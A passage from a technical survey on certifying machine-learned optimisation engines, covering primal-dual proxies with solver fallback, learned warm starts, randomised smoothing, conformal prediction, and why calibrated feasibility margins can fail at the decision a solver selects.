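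These layers rely on simple constraints. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024) note in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* that only a handful of learning methods guarantee feasibility, and only for convex constraints. The AC power flow equations are not convex, so a proxy for that problem would need another way to produce a feasible plan.

### Learning the prices

A realistic problem has a dual variable for every constraint, and these variables have to be consistent with each other. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck show that the network does not have to learn this consistency. It predicts the dual variables for the main constraints, and a *completion* step calculates the rest.

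Completion is simplest when every variable has a finite lower and upper limit, as a generator's output does. Let rᵢ be the cost of variable i minus its value at the predicted prices. The price of its lower limit is max(0, rᵢ), and the price of its upper limit is max(0, −rᵢ). In the example, a predicted price of 5 gives plant 1 an r of 2 − 5 = −3, so its capacity has a price of 3, which equals its profit per unit. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck prove that completion gives the highest lower limit on the minimum cost obtainable from the predicted prices. Training raises this limit on average over many instances, so it doesn't need their solutions.

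On linear relaxations of knapsack problems, the limits were on average between 0.07% and 1.93% below the optimum, depending on problem size, and never more than 3.31% below it. On nonlinear production-planning problems, the averages were between 0.23% and 1.03%, but the worst limit was 21.68% below the optimum. That limit is still valid, but a user who demands a gap of at most 1% would have to reject the decision, however good it was.

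For integer decisions, even the best prices can leave a gap. Suppose that each plant must run at full output or not at all, and that surplus power is harmless. The cheapest way to meet a demand of 10 is then to run plant 2 alone, at a cost of 50. The prices still give a lower bound of only 32, because the bound leaves out the all-or-nothing requirement. The engine would therefore report a gap of 18 for an optimal decision. The truckload study has a similar difficulty. It splits the certified gap into loss from the policy and slack from the relaxation, and finds that neither faster policies nor more solver iterations reduce the slack.

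### Accept or fall back

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* combines these parts in one engine with two networks, each with four hidden layers of 256 units. The first network predicts the generator outputs, and a repair layer balances them against demand. The second predicts a price for total demand and one for each line, and the completion step supplies the other prices. The engine then subtracts the proved lower limit from the cost of the plan. It returns the plan if the difference is within the user's tolerance and otherwise sends the problem to a classical solver.

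When the tolerance is a percentage, the engine divides the gap by the proved limit, since the optimum is unknown. In the two-plant example, a price of 5 gives 3/32, or 9.4%, and a price of 4 gives 7/28, or 25%. With a 10% tolerance, the engine would accept the plan at the first price but call the solver at the second, although the plan is the same. A poor price can therefore cause an unnecessary solver call, but it can't make the engine accept a plan that is outside the tolerance.

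Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, who designed the engine, trained both networks together to reduce the gap between cost and limit. One version of the training ignores gaps already below 1%, so it concentrates on cases that would trigger the fallback. They ran their tests on three benchmark grids, with 240,000 unseen demand cases each, as many as in a one-day simulation with hourly steps and 10,000 scenarios.

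| Grid | Classical solver, all cases | Networks alone, all cases | Speed-up, 0.5% tolerance | Speed-up, 1% tolerance | Speed-up, 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 2× | 1,783× | 2,164× |
| 2,869 buses | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 50× | 388× | 1,799× |
| 9,241 buses | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 64× | 925× | 1,113× |

The speed-ups account for the time spent on fallbacks. They compare a data-centre graphics processor with 24 ordinary processors, so part of the gain comes from the hardware. But the solver used for comparison was already fast. It added line limits only when a plan violated them, which made it about 250 times as fast as a standard formulation on the largest grid.

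The results don't include the share of cases certified, but one can estimate it from the speed-ups. At a 1% tolerance, the fallbacks took at most about 0.2% of the time the solver needed for the whole batch. If the rejected cases were about as hard as the rest, the engine certified at least roughly 99.8% of cases. At a 0.5% tolerance on the smallest grid, the solver did about half its usual work, so about half the cases probably failed certification. Networks trained on the whole gap did better at that tolerance, with a 168-fold speed-up.

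This study also uses soft line limits, so a plan certified to within 1% of the optimum may still overload a line if the penalty fits within that 1%.

### What the per-decision check gives up

Klamkin and his co-authors reject advance verification as too pessimistic, because a single terrible input can rule out a proxy that is nearly always accurate. Their check also works with any type of network, including their own, whose smooth activation functions have no exact MILP encoding. The user chooses the tolerance, whereas advance verification gives whatever limit can be proved.

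The argument is convincing when a solver is available and there is time to use it. The solver takes about 0.07 seconds on average for a single case on the 9,241-bus grid, so an operator who dispatches every five minutes has ample time to fall back on it, but also gains little from the proxy. The time savings come from large simulations, where the guarantee covers the quality of plans but not running time. If demand moves away from the training data, every accepted plan is still within tolerance, but the engine may reject most plans, and a batch that took less than a second could take twelve minutes. Only an analysis over the whole input set could rule this out.

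The check also covers only the input the engine receives. If a sensor reads a demand of 10 when the true demand is 12, the engine certifies 5 units from each plant. The certificate is correct for a demand of 10, but customers are 2 units short. A feasibility or regret margin for misread inputs therefore requires a separate proof over a perturbation set.

### Leaving the proof to an exact solver

Another way to certify each decision is to keep the exact solver and use the trained model only to speed it up. The solver's stopping rule then proves that the decision is optimal. The simplex method stops when no reduced cost is negative, wherever it started. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) states that branch and bound "does not terminate before finding an optimal solution and proving its optimality".

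A model can also supply the node-selection rule, which decides which open branch the solver explores next. *Evo-B&B* (2026) uses a language model to evolve the branching and node-selection rules together, since each affects the situations in which the other is applied. Bad advice can make the search much slower. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs a rule that departs from strong branching, a slow but effective rule, only in the first few levels, and proves a lower bound on the size of the resulting tree.

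A model that removes parts of the problem before the solver starts is more dangerous, because it may remove the best decision. *CASP* (2026) therefore pairs its predictions with certificates that a program can check, and keeps a classical approximation algorithm as a fallback. The paper tests the system on adversarial certificates.

Warm starts save less time than the drop in iterations suggests. Parker, Ripsman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Warm Starts for the Simplex Method from Measured Solver Cost*, trained a network to predict the final corner of a linear program. On 25 classes of problem, the predicted starts removed about two thirds of the iterations but only a third of the time, because the early iterations, which a good start skips, need less than half as much computing as the later ones. A second model, trained on measurements of the computing used, decides whether and how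 to use the prediction, and it reduced the total time to about half. On six unfamiliar classes, the predicted starts were 42% slower than the solver's own, although the uncertainty was wide.

For AC power flow, the choice of baseline matters even more. *WARP* (Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose, 2026) examines earlier claims that predicted starts cut iterations by 30–46%. Those studies compared their starts with a flat voltage profile, but the solvers' default is the midpoint of each variable's range, and no method that predicted only the decision beat it. On a 118-bus grid, the solver needed 22.6 iterations from the midpoint and 23.7 from the true optimal decision. Solvers of this type approach the optimum from inside the feasible region, and starting on its boundary hinders them. Predicting the prices and the solver's other internal values as well as the decision reduced the count to 5.4.

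Predicted prices can also give an exact solver a starting point for assignment problems, such as matching workers to jobs. *Learning-Augmented Scalable Linear Assignment Problem Optimization via Neural Dual Warm-Starts* (2026) presents a method that first tests the quality of the prices and falls back if they are poor. The fallback was rarely needed in the paper's experiments.

A guarantee inherited from the solver is only as strong as the solver's own. In AC power flow, the usual solvers establish that no small change improves the decision, but a larger one might. Numerical tolerances can weaken the guarantee for linear programs as well. In one class of badly scaled linear programs, Parker and colleagues found that the solver, when given a learned starting point, sometimes accepted a solution as optimal when its cost was up to 20% too high, so they added a separate optimality check.

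## What does a calibrated probability of robustness promise?

When a verifier runs out of time, its proved bound may be hundreds of times larger than the worst case it has found. A user may then accept a weaker statement that takes less computation, such as a limit on how often the property fails. Sampling gives such a limit directly. Randomised smoothing turns the engine into a vote over noisy inputs, and the vote has a robustness margin of its own. Conformal prediction builds ranges that contain the true value at a stated average rate. These methods all treat the engine as a black box, so they also work with solvers and networks that no verifier can handle.

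### Sampling with an exact binomial limit

Suppose a user draws 3,000 inputs independently from the distribution the engine will face, runs the engine on each, and finds no violation. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.0998%. The user can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n draws without a failure give an upper limit of

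1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of a wrong statement, here 5%. If some draws fail, the limit is the failure rate at which so few failures would have probability α. One failure in 3,000 raises it to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

These are *Clopper–Pearson* limits. Statisticians call them exact because they use the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that they are cautious. The number of failures is a whole number, so a 95% limit usually holds more than 95% of the time. He gives a randomised version that holds exactly as often as stated.

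A system with a low failure rate can still fail on some inputs. If the failing inputs have a total probability of one in a million, a test of 3,000 draws has only a 0.3% chance of hitting one. The test nearly always passes, and its conclusion that the failure rate is below 0.1% is true. But an adversary who can choose the input needs only one that fails, and can use it every time. Even without an adversary, an engine that makes ten million decisions a year would fail about ten times. A robustness certificate would rule out such inputs, however rare they are. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) makes the same distinction for learned controllers, where bounds on the violation rate need not cover the worst case.

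Some recent work uses the word "certified" for radii that depend on samples. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, look for the amount by which an attacker may alter a classifier's training data before its accuracy drops too far. They train the classifier many times on altered data, fit a second network that separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones, and check that network on N fresh scenarios. With confidence 1 − β, its conditions then fail with probability at most ε, provided that

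N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

This is the zero-failure formula rearranged. For ε = 0.1% and β = 5%, it requires 2,995 scenarios, each with its own training run. The theorem is stated for all alterations within the radius, but ε is a probability over scenarios drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker who searches for the most harmful alteration does not draw from that distribution.

A verifier can also use sampling in an intermediate step. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates each neuron's range from random inputs and uses the estimates in linear bound propagation. The final bounds are much tighter than ordinary ones but hold only at a stated confidence. Venzke's team similarly used 100,000 samples to fix ReLU states, but gave no confidence level.

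*BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to check whether a property holds with at least a given probability. It splits the problem until the lower bound on that probability reaches the threshold or the upper bound falls below it. Because it estimates the probabilities from samples, each verdict has a confidence level, which exceeded 99.99% in more than 99.5% of the settled cases. The study also counted the remaining settled cases as successes.

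### Testing more than once

A 95% limit is valid for one test. An engine that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes a 3,000-draw test about 5% of the time. If a team builds twenty such engines and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team has the same chance of reporting a pass if it tests one engine twenty times with fresh draws and reports only the best result.

The usual remedy is to divide α by the number of tests. For a total error of 5% over twenty tests, this only about doubles the draws needed per test, from 2,995 to 5,989. The team has to fix the number of tests in advance, including tests of versions it later abandons.

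Often the user doesn't know in advance how many draws will be enough. Voráček points out that if the number is fixed, ten draws may show that certification is hopeless, and the rest are then wasted. Or 100,000 draws may be too few, and the user cannot add more because the first test has used up α. He replaces the single limit with a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that are all valid at once with probability 1 − α. One version recalculates the limits after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on draws and allows the kth calculation an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α, so the user can stop at any point. The draws must still be independent, and the engine must stay the same throughout.

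### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a claim about every input within some distance if the user agrees to replace the engine with a smoothed version of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define this version for classifiers. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the answer that the original gives most often over all such noise. Suppose that the top answer has a vote share of at least p_A and every other answer has a share of at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input closer, in straight-line distance, than

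R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, users set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With noise σ = 0.5 and a lower limit p_A = 0.99 on the probability of the majority vote, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the function whose majority is easiest to overturn among all those that give answer A a share of 0.99. This function has a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the input, at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance d towards the boundary lowers A's share to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), which reaches one half at d = 2.326σ. Cohen and his co-authors also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

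The theorem holds for any voting function, including a whole decision engine, with each possible decision as an answer. In the supplier example, the engine chooses A until the fuel index passes 2, and the index is currently 1. With σ = 0.5, A gets 97.7% of the votes, which is Φ(2), so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This equals the exact decision margin because the example has a single flat boundary.

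The user can't compute a complicated engine's vote share exactly, so they estimate it. Cohen and colleagues guess the top answer from 100 noisy copies, then use 100,000 more to find a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on its share. The resulting radius is valid with confidence 1 − α, with α set to 0.1%. In the supplier example, 977 votes for A out of 1,000 would give a lower limit of about 0.958 and a radius of 0.87 instead of 1.

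This confidence differs from the one in the sampling test because the only randomness is the noise the user adds. The user needs no assumption about where inputs come from, and the guarantee applies to each input separately. An adversary may even pick the input, but must not be able to predict the noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore assumes fresh noise for every query. Errors also accumulate over many inputs, so at α = 0.1%, up to ten of every 10,000 attempts may, on average, return a false radius.

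The certificate covers only the smoothed engine, so the operator has to use the majority decision. Predicting that decision takes far fewer votes than certifying it, but if the vote is too close, the engine abstains and the operator has to decide some other way. On a large image benchmark, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

### When every vote needs a solver

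Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to compute 100,000 votes for a small image and 110 seconds for a large one. In a decision engine, each vote requires solving an optimisation problem. The table gives the time for one decision on one processor. The 0.07 seconds is the average solve time on the 9,241-bus grid in the last section, and one minute represents the solve time for a modest MILP.

| Votes | What they buy | At 0.07 s per solve | At 1 minute per solve |
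|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | a quick prediction, no radius | 7 s | 1.7 hours |
| 688 | a lower limit of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, if all votes agree | 48 s | 11 hours |
| 2,169 | Voráček's average for one radius on small images | 2.5 min | 36 hours |
| 100,000 | the standard certificate | 1.9 hours | 69 days |

The solves are independent, so a thousand processors would shorten these times about a thousandfold. Stopping early also saves time. To decide whether an image was robust at a chosen radius, Voráček needed an average of 531 to 2,169 votes, depending on the radius. An earlier adaptive method needed 1,976 to 4,623. An image needs the most votes when its vote share is close to the level that the chosen radius requires.

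Extra votes increase the radius very slowly. At 99.9% confidence, 3,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of 2.83σ and 100,000 certify 3.81σ. The user could instead choose a larger σ, but more noise produces more inputs that lead to other decisions, which lowers the vote share.

Many engines have no majority output to certify. A power dispatch changes slightly with every change in the forecast, so each noisy copy of the input may produce a different plan. The user can instead ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the plan meets an emissions cap. If at least 99% of noisy copies produce a plan that meets the cap at the nominal input and σ is 0.5, then at any input within 0.5 of it, at least about 91% still do, because Φ(2.326 − 1) = 0.908. This doesn't certify the plan the engine makes without noise. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) develops smoothing certificates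 for continuous outputs. In its test on one image of a digit, the estimated radius was within 10% of the theoretical value with 5,000 samples and within 5% with 10,000.

Averaging the decisions is another option. *PyEPO* (2022), a software library for predict-then-optimise, includes a training method that adds noise to the predicted costs several times, solves each resulting problem and averages the solutions. An average of feasible decisions may not be feasible itself. It is feasible if a load can be divided between two routes, but a single lorry cannot take 60% of one route and 40% of another. The method is meant for training, where it supplies useful gradients. Even there it takes a lot of computation because, as *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2023) explains, estimating each gradient involves solving every sampled problem.

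Averaging can also do harm. *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every time step. In its example, the system's state doubles at each step unless the controller counteracts it with a push between −1 and 1. When the noise is very large, about half of the noisy copies produce a full push one way and half the other way, so the average push is close to zero and the state keeps growing. The averaged controller may also violate limits on the state. The paper instead adds a penalty to the objective that rises steeply near each constraint. This smooths the controller with one solve per decision and keeps it within its limits.

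### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with the error between a forecast and the true value. In the split version, the user sets aside calibration cases not used in training and scores each one, for example by the absolute error of a demand forecast. For 90% coverage with n cases, the threshold is the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 15 MW, a forecast of 500 MW becomes a range from 485 to 515 MW.

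The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. The guarantee holds for any distribution, even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces wide ranges. A solver that plans for every demand in the range meets demand at least 90% of the time, because demand does not depend on the plan. The 90% guarantee may not hold when the solver chooses among many predictions, because it tends to favour those whose errors make an option look good.

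The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, and a user has only one calibration set. If no scores tie, the coverage obtained with a particular set follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points. Around 6% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

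A user who wants assurance about their own calibration set can choose a higher threshold. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 97.5% confidence. Coverage falls short only if at least 95 of the 99 scores are in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a binomial probability of 2.5%.

### Groups, shifts and time

Average coverage can be high even when the ranges often miss the true value in one group of cases. Suppose that 20% of days are stormy, and that a forecaster's ranges contain the true demand on 97.5% of ordinary days but only 60% of stormy ones. Average coverage is then 90%, although the ranges miss the true demand on 40% of stormy days, when the operator needs them most.

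Group-wise conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, which gives 90% coverage on stormy days and on ordinary ones. The user has to define the groups in advance and know which group a new case belongs to. Each group also needs its own calibration cases. With 19 stormy days, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, and the standard deviation of the coverage is 6.5 percentage points. Coverage varies more in smaller groups, and the method can't calibrate for individual inputs, because two cases almost never have the same input when the data are continuous.

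A change in the mix of inputs breaks exchangeability. If the share of stormy days rises to 60%, the coverage of the original ranges drops to 75%, even though the forecaster is no worse on either kind of day. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration case by its input's new frequency divided by its old one. Stormy days are now three times as common, so they get a weight of 3, while ordinary days are half as common and get 0.5. The threshold is then set by weighted rank.

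The weights must be right, which is difficult when the user has to estimate them from data. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must also stay the same. If storms now affect demand differently, reweighting old storms will not help. There are also no cases to reweight for a kind of weather that never occurred in the calibration data. Even when the weights are correct, 100 cases with these weights are only about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, by a common rule of thumb.

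Successive hours are not exchangeable either, because today's errors resemble yesterday's. Online conformal methods drop the assumption and adjust the ranges as results arrive. In a standard version, the target miss rate αₜ changes after each hour according to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the target and so widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. When αₜ falls below 0, the method returns a range that includes every possible value, so it cannot miss. When αₜ rises above 1, it returns an empty range, which always misses. This keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates then shows that the long-run miss rate must approach 10%. With γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the rate over a year of hourly forecasts is within about 1 point of 10%, whatever sequence of demands occurs.

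This guarantee requires no assumption about probability, but the engine has to receive the true value soon after each forecast. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so the ranges may miss the true value throughout a storm and very wide ranges afterwards can restore the average. An unlimited range counts as a success, but no solver can make a feasible plan for unlimited demand.

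### Adversarial inputs

An attacker who alters an input makes it unlike the calibration cases. Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage under small bounded perturbations, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Robust conformal prediction restores coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines the goal as a set that contains the truth with the stated probability even if every test input has been moved by up to ε. The method calculates how much such a move could change the score and enlarges the set accordingly.

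The verifiers described earlier can do this for a demand forecast. Suppose a verifier proves that no perturbation of size ε moves the forecast by more than 4 MW. True demand is within 15 MW of the clean forecast at least 90% of the time, and the forecast the engine receives is within 4 MW of the clean one. A range of 19 MW either side of the received forecast therefore contains true demand at least 90% of the time under any such attack.

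The bound on the score can come from several sources. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists a method that uses neural network verification, and the Lipschitz study uses networks built to have limited sensitivity. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses smoothing, which needs no access to the network's weights. All of these guarantees hold for the worst attack within ε, but only on average over clean inputs, which must be exchangeable with the calibration data. Probabilistically robust conformal prediction sets a threshold for perturbations as well as for data, so it guarantees coverage for most perturbations but not all.

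### Predicting the certificate

Two methods from 2026 combine smoothing with conformal calibration to avoid collecting most of the votes. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote share from a single pass. It then collects real votes on a calibration set, calculates a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on each share, and subtracts that limit from the predicted share to get a score. The conformal rank rule turns these scores into a safety deduction δ. If the network predicts 0.97 and δ is 0.02, the user treats the share as 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then 0.82 instead of 0.94.

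On image benchmarks, the method correctly classified and certified a share of images within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary smoothing, which used up to 10,000 votes per image. Its savings offset the computation spent on initial votes and training after about 100,000 queries. An engine that makes a decision every five minutes would take almost a year to make that many queries, and its inputs may well drift away from the calibration data in that time.

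The guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing. Park and colleagues' radius holds with probability 1 − β − γ, where β allows for error in counting votes and γ for the conformal step. That probability is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it is not a guarantee for any particular input. It also does not cover inputs that an attacker has already altered, because they do not come from that distribution.

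Zargarbashi and colleagues do allow for altered inputs. They calibrate a quick test that approves or rejects each input, so that the rate of false approvals stays below a limit such as 5% under any attack within the radius. Because an attack can raise this rate, in one version the test has to meet a stricter limit on noisy copies of the calibration inputs. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, keeping the rate below 5% under attack requires a limit of about 2.7% on those copies, by the same formula used for the vote share in smoothing.

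On a large image benchmark, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images, using 2,000 passes through the network for each. The quick test accepted 56% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to find the majority answer. Applying ordinary smoothing to the images it rejected raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per image. If each pass required solving an optimisation problem, even the quick test would make the engine take about fifty times as long.

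The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. A test that approves 56% of inputs could therefore meet the limit even if 9% of its approvals were false, and a test that approves 10% could meet it even if about half were false. Zargarbashi and colleagues also warn that the rate can exceed the limit for a particular calibration set, and that the guarantee does not cover individual classes or subgroups.

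## Does the probability still hold for the decision the solver picks?

A calibrated probability describes cases drawn at random, but a solver picks the decision with the best objective value among those that seem to satisfy the constraints. A model's errors can make a bad decision seem feasible or better than it is, so a model that is right about almost every decision may still be wrong about the one the solver returns.

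Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans and a model that judges whether each one is feasible, with an independent 1% chance of error on each. Suppose also that the 300 cheapest plans are all infeasible, perhaps because they save money by cutting capacity. The solver returns the cheapest plan that the model accepts, so it returns an infeasible plan if the model wrongly accepts any of those 300. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would still be about 26%.

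Predicted costs have the same problem. If 1,000 plans all truly cost the same and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest predicted cost is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the true cost. Real errors are rarely independent because similar plans tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect.

### Constraints learned from data

The problem is most serious when the model is one of the solver's constraints, as in the food baskets of Maragno and colleagues. The modeller adds the trained model to the MILP, with the decision variables as its inputs. A neural network uses the ReLU encoding described earlier. A decision tree gets one binary variable per leaf. Exactly one of these variables must equal 1, and further constraints make the decision pass every test on the path to that variable's leaf. A final constraint requires the prediction to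 reach a threshold.

The solver then proves that its decision is feasible and, within a tolerance, optimal for this program. If the model predicts an output of 50.2 for a reactor that really produces 47, the solver's proof that the prediction is at least 50 is correct, but it does not apply to the reactor's real output.

One remedy is to train several models on random resamples of the data and require most of them to accept the decision. This often helps but gives no guarantee, because models trained on overlapping data can make the same errors. Each added model also makes the MILP larger.

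### A calibrated margin inside the program

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* replaces the ensemble with a safety margin from conformal prediction. The method, C-MICL, trains one network to predict the constrained quantity and a second to predict the size of the first one's error. It then divides each actual error in a held-out calibration set by its predicted size and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these ratios, q. The MILP must keep the whole interval

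prediction ± q × predicted error

within the permitted range. If a reactor has to produce at least 50, q is 1.5 and the predicted error is 2, the prediction has to be at least 53. The margin adds a second network and at most two linear constraints. Because q is computed beforehand, more calibration data does not make the program larger.

When the network predicts a class instead of a number, the method needs no second network. It uses the calibration set to find how low the network's score for a class must be to rule that class out. The MILP then allows a food basket only if every undesirable class is ruled out.

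The stated guarantee is that a decision the program accepts is truly feasible with probability at least 90%. The experiments support this figure. In the first, the solver chose the gas flows, temperature and dimensions of a methane reactor for 100 random cost vectors. C-MICL reached 90% feasibility with all four model types tested. No single model without a margin did, and ensembles came close only with neural networks. With neural networks, C-MICL's objective values were about 7% worse than the ensembles', but the solver found its decisions about a hundred times faster.

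On the food baskets, C-MICL was the only method to reach 90%, and its costs were within about 1% of the other methods' costs. That test is less direct because it used another neural network, trained on twice as many baskets, to assess palatability.

### Why the proof does not settle the matter

The guarantee assumes that coverage among truly feasible points is the same whether or not the program accepts them. The same must hold for truly infeasible points. Group-wise calibration would give at least 90% coverage in both groups.

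The preprint's coverage assumption fails for infeasible decisions that the program accepts. The program accepts a decision only if its whole interval lies within the permitted range. An infeasible decision's true value lies outside that range, so the interval cannot contain it. Coverage among accepted infeasible decisions is therefore zero, but the proof requires at least 90%. Both can hold only if the program never accepts an infeasible decision, which is a stronger result than the theorem. The abstract of the published conference version keeps the same assumption.

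Without the assumption, conformal prediction still guarantees that at most about 10% of random designs are both accepted and infeasible. But if the program accepts only 20% of designs, up to half of the accepted designs could be infeasible, and the solver chooses from among them.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that coverage at random inputs does not limit how often the solver's decision is infeasible. In their example, a design has two settings, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and is feasible if u + v ≤ 1. The model ignores u and predicts that every design with v ≤ 1 is feasible. Its error equals u, so a margin with 90% coverage is about 0.9, and the program accepts designs with v ≤ 0.1.

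Only about 5% of the accepted designs are infeasible, but the solver may still pick one of them. If the objective rewards high values of both settings, the solver picks u = 1 and v = 0.1, which is infeasible because the sum is 1.1. If the objective penalises u instead, the solver picks u = 0 and the design is feasible. The failure rate is the share of objectives that reward u, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. A margin with 99% coverage has the same failure rate, because when the objective rewards both settings the solver picks u = 1 and v = 0.01, which is still infeasible.

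Thind and colleagues also measured the effect on three simulated systems: the methane reactor, the Williams–Otto chemical plant, and a water network, modelled on Hanoi's, that must maintain a minimum pressure at every junction. The table shows averages over five runs with 200 objectives each.

| System | Random inputs covered by the margin | Infeasible decisions, no margin | Infeasible decisions, with margin |
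|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 91% | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 91% | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 91% | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In 6 of the 15 runs, the margin slightly increased the number of infeasible decisions.

A second experiment suggests that coverage was low because of the solver's choice of decision, rather than because the margin is weak near the edge of the accepted region, where solvers tend to end up. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher for random points equally close to the edge than for the solver's decisions. When a penalty in the objective pulled the solver back towards a safe interior point, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

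This experiment included the methane reactor with a neural network and the same type of margin as C-MICL. The margin covered at least 95.5% of random inputs but only 17% to 46% of the solver's decisions, depending on the run. This does not directly contradict C-MICL's 90% feasibility rate, because a decision outside the margin can still be feasible if it has output to spare. A decision at the edge of the accepted region has no output to spare, so it is infeasible if the margin does not cover it.

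In a further comparison, C-MICL at its published setting returned infeasible decisions for 33% of objectives on the reactor. That comparison was not a replication, because it used a different kind of prediction model and two of its five families of objectives steered the solver towards points where the model was too optimistic. C-MICL's 90% rate therefore still holds for the objectives it was tested on, but there is no sound proof that it extends to others.

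Demanding higher coverage helps, but at a large loss in the objective. On the reactor, raising the target from 90% to 99% protected every decision based on a fitted formula but made the objective values 20% to 26% worse. With a neural network, coverage of the chosen decisions still ranged from 76% to 96%. Reweighting the calibration cases, the usual remedy when the mix of inputs changes, does not work. When the learned constraint is tight, the decision lies exactly on the edge of the accepted region. A random input has zero probability of falling there, so no finite weight can make the calibration cases represent the decision.

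### Calibrating on the solver's own decisions

Thind and colleagues instead test the decisions that the solver returns. They fix a margin, draw new objectives at random, solve each one and check in a simulator whether the decision is feasible. The standard Clopper–Pearson limit then applies to the share of infeasible decisions, because each objective is an independent trial of the whole engine, including the solver.

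The study compared margins of five shapes, some constant and some wider where the model is less accurate. For each cost level, it tuned all five to that level, kept the one with the fewest failures on 300 objectives, and tested that margin on 300 new objectives. The aim was 95% confidence that no certified margin fails on more than 12% of objectives. Because this confidence had to cover all 40 margins tested, a margin could be certified only if it failed on at most 19 of the 300 new objectives, or 6.3%.

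Of the 40 margins, 28 were certified and 12 were rejected. The team then tested 30 of the 40 on another 200 objectives each. The 22 certified margins in this group each failed at most 5% of the time, while the 8 rejected ones failed 13% to 20% of the time.

Data from the solver's decisions can also improve the margin. The next table compares a correction fitted partly to errors at those decisions with other methods. It gives the share of infeasible decisions at the same average cost as C-MICL. Some averages cover fewer than five runs.

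| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL, error model retrained on the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

The retrained version shows that extra data explains much of the gain on the reactor but almost none on the water network. The ensemble did slightly better than the correction on the water network, where the prediction model was already very accurate.

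Certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs, including those used to choose its shape. That many checks would be impractical for something like palatability, where each one would mean asking people about a real basket. The certificate also holds only on average, over objectives drawn the same way as the test objectives. With five equally common families of objectives, a margin could fail on 60% of one family and never on the others, and still meet the 12% target.

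### Fixing the set before the solver chooses

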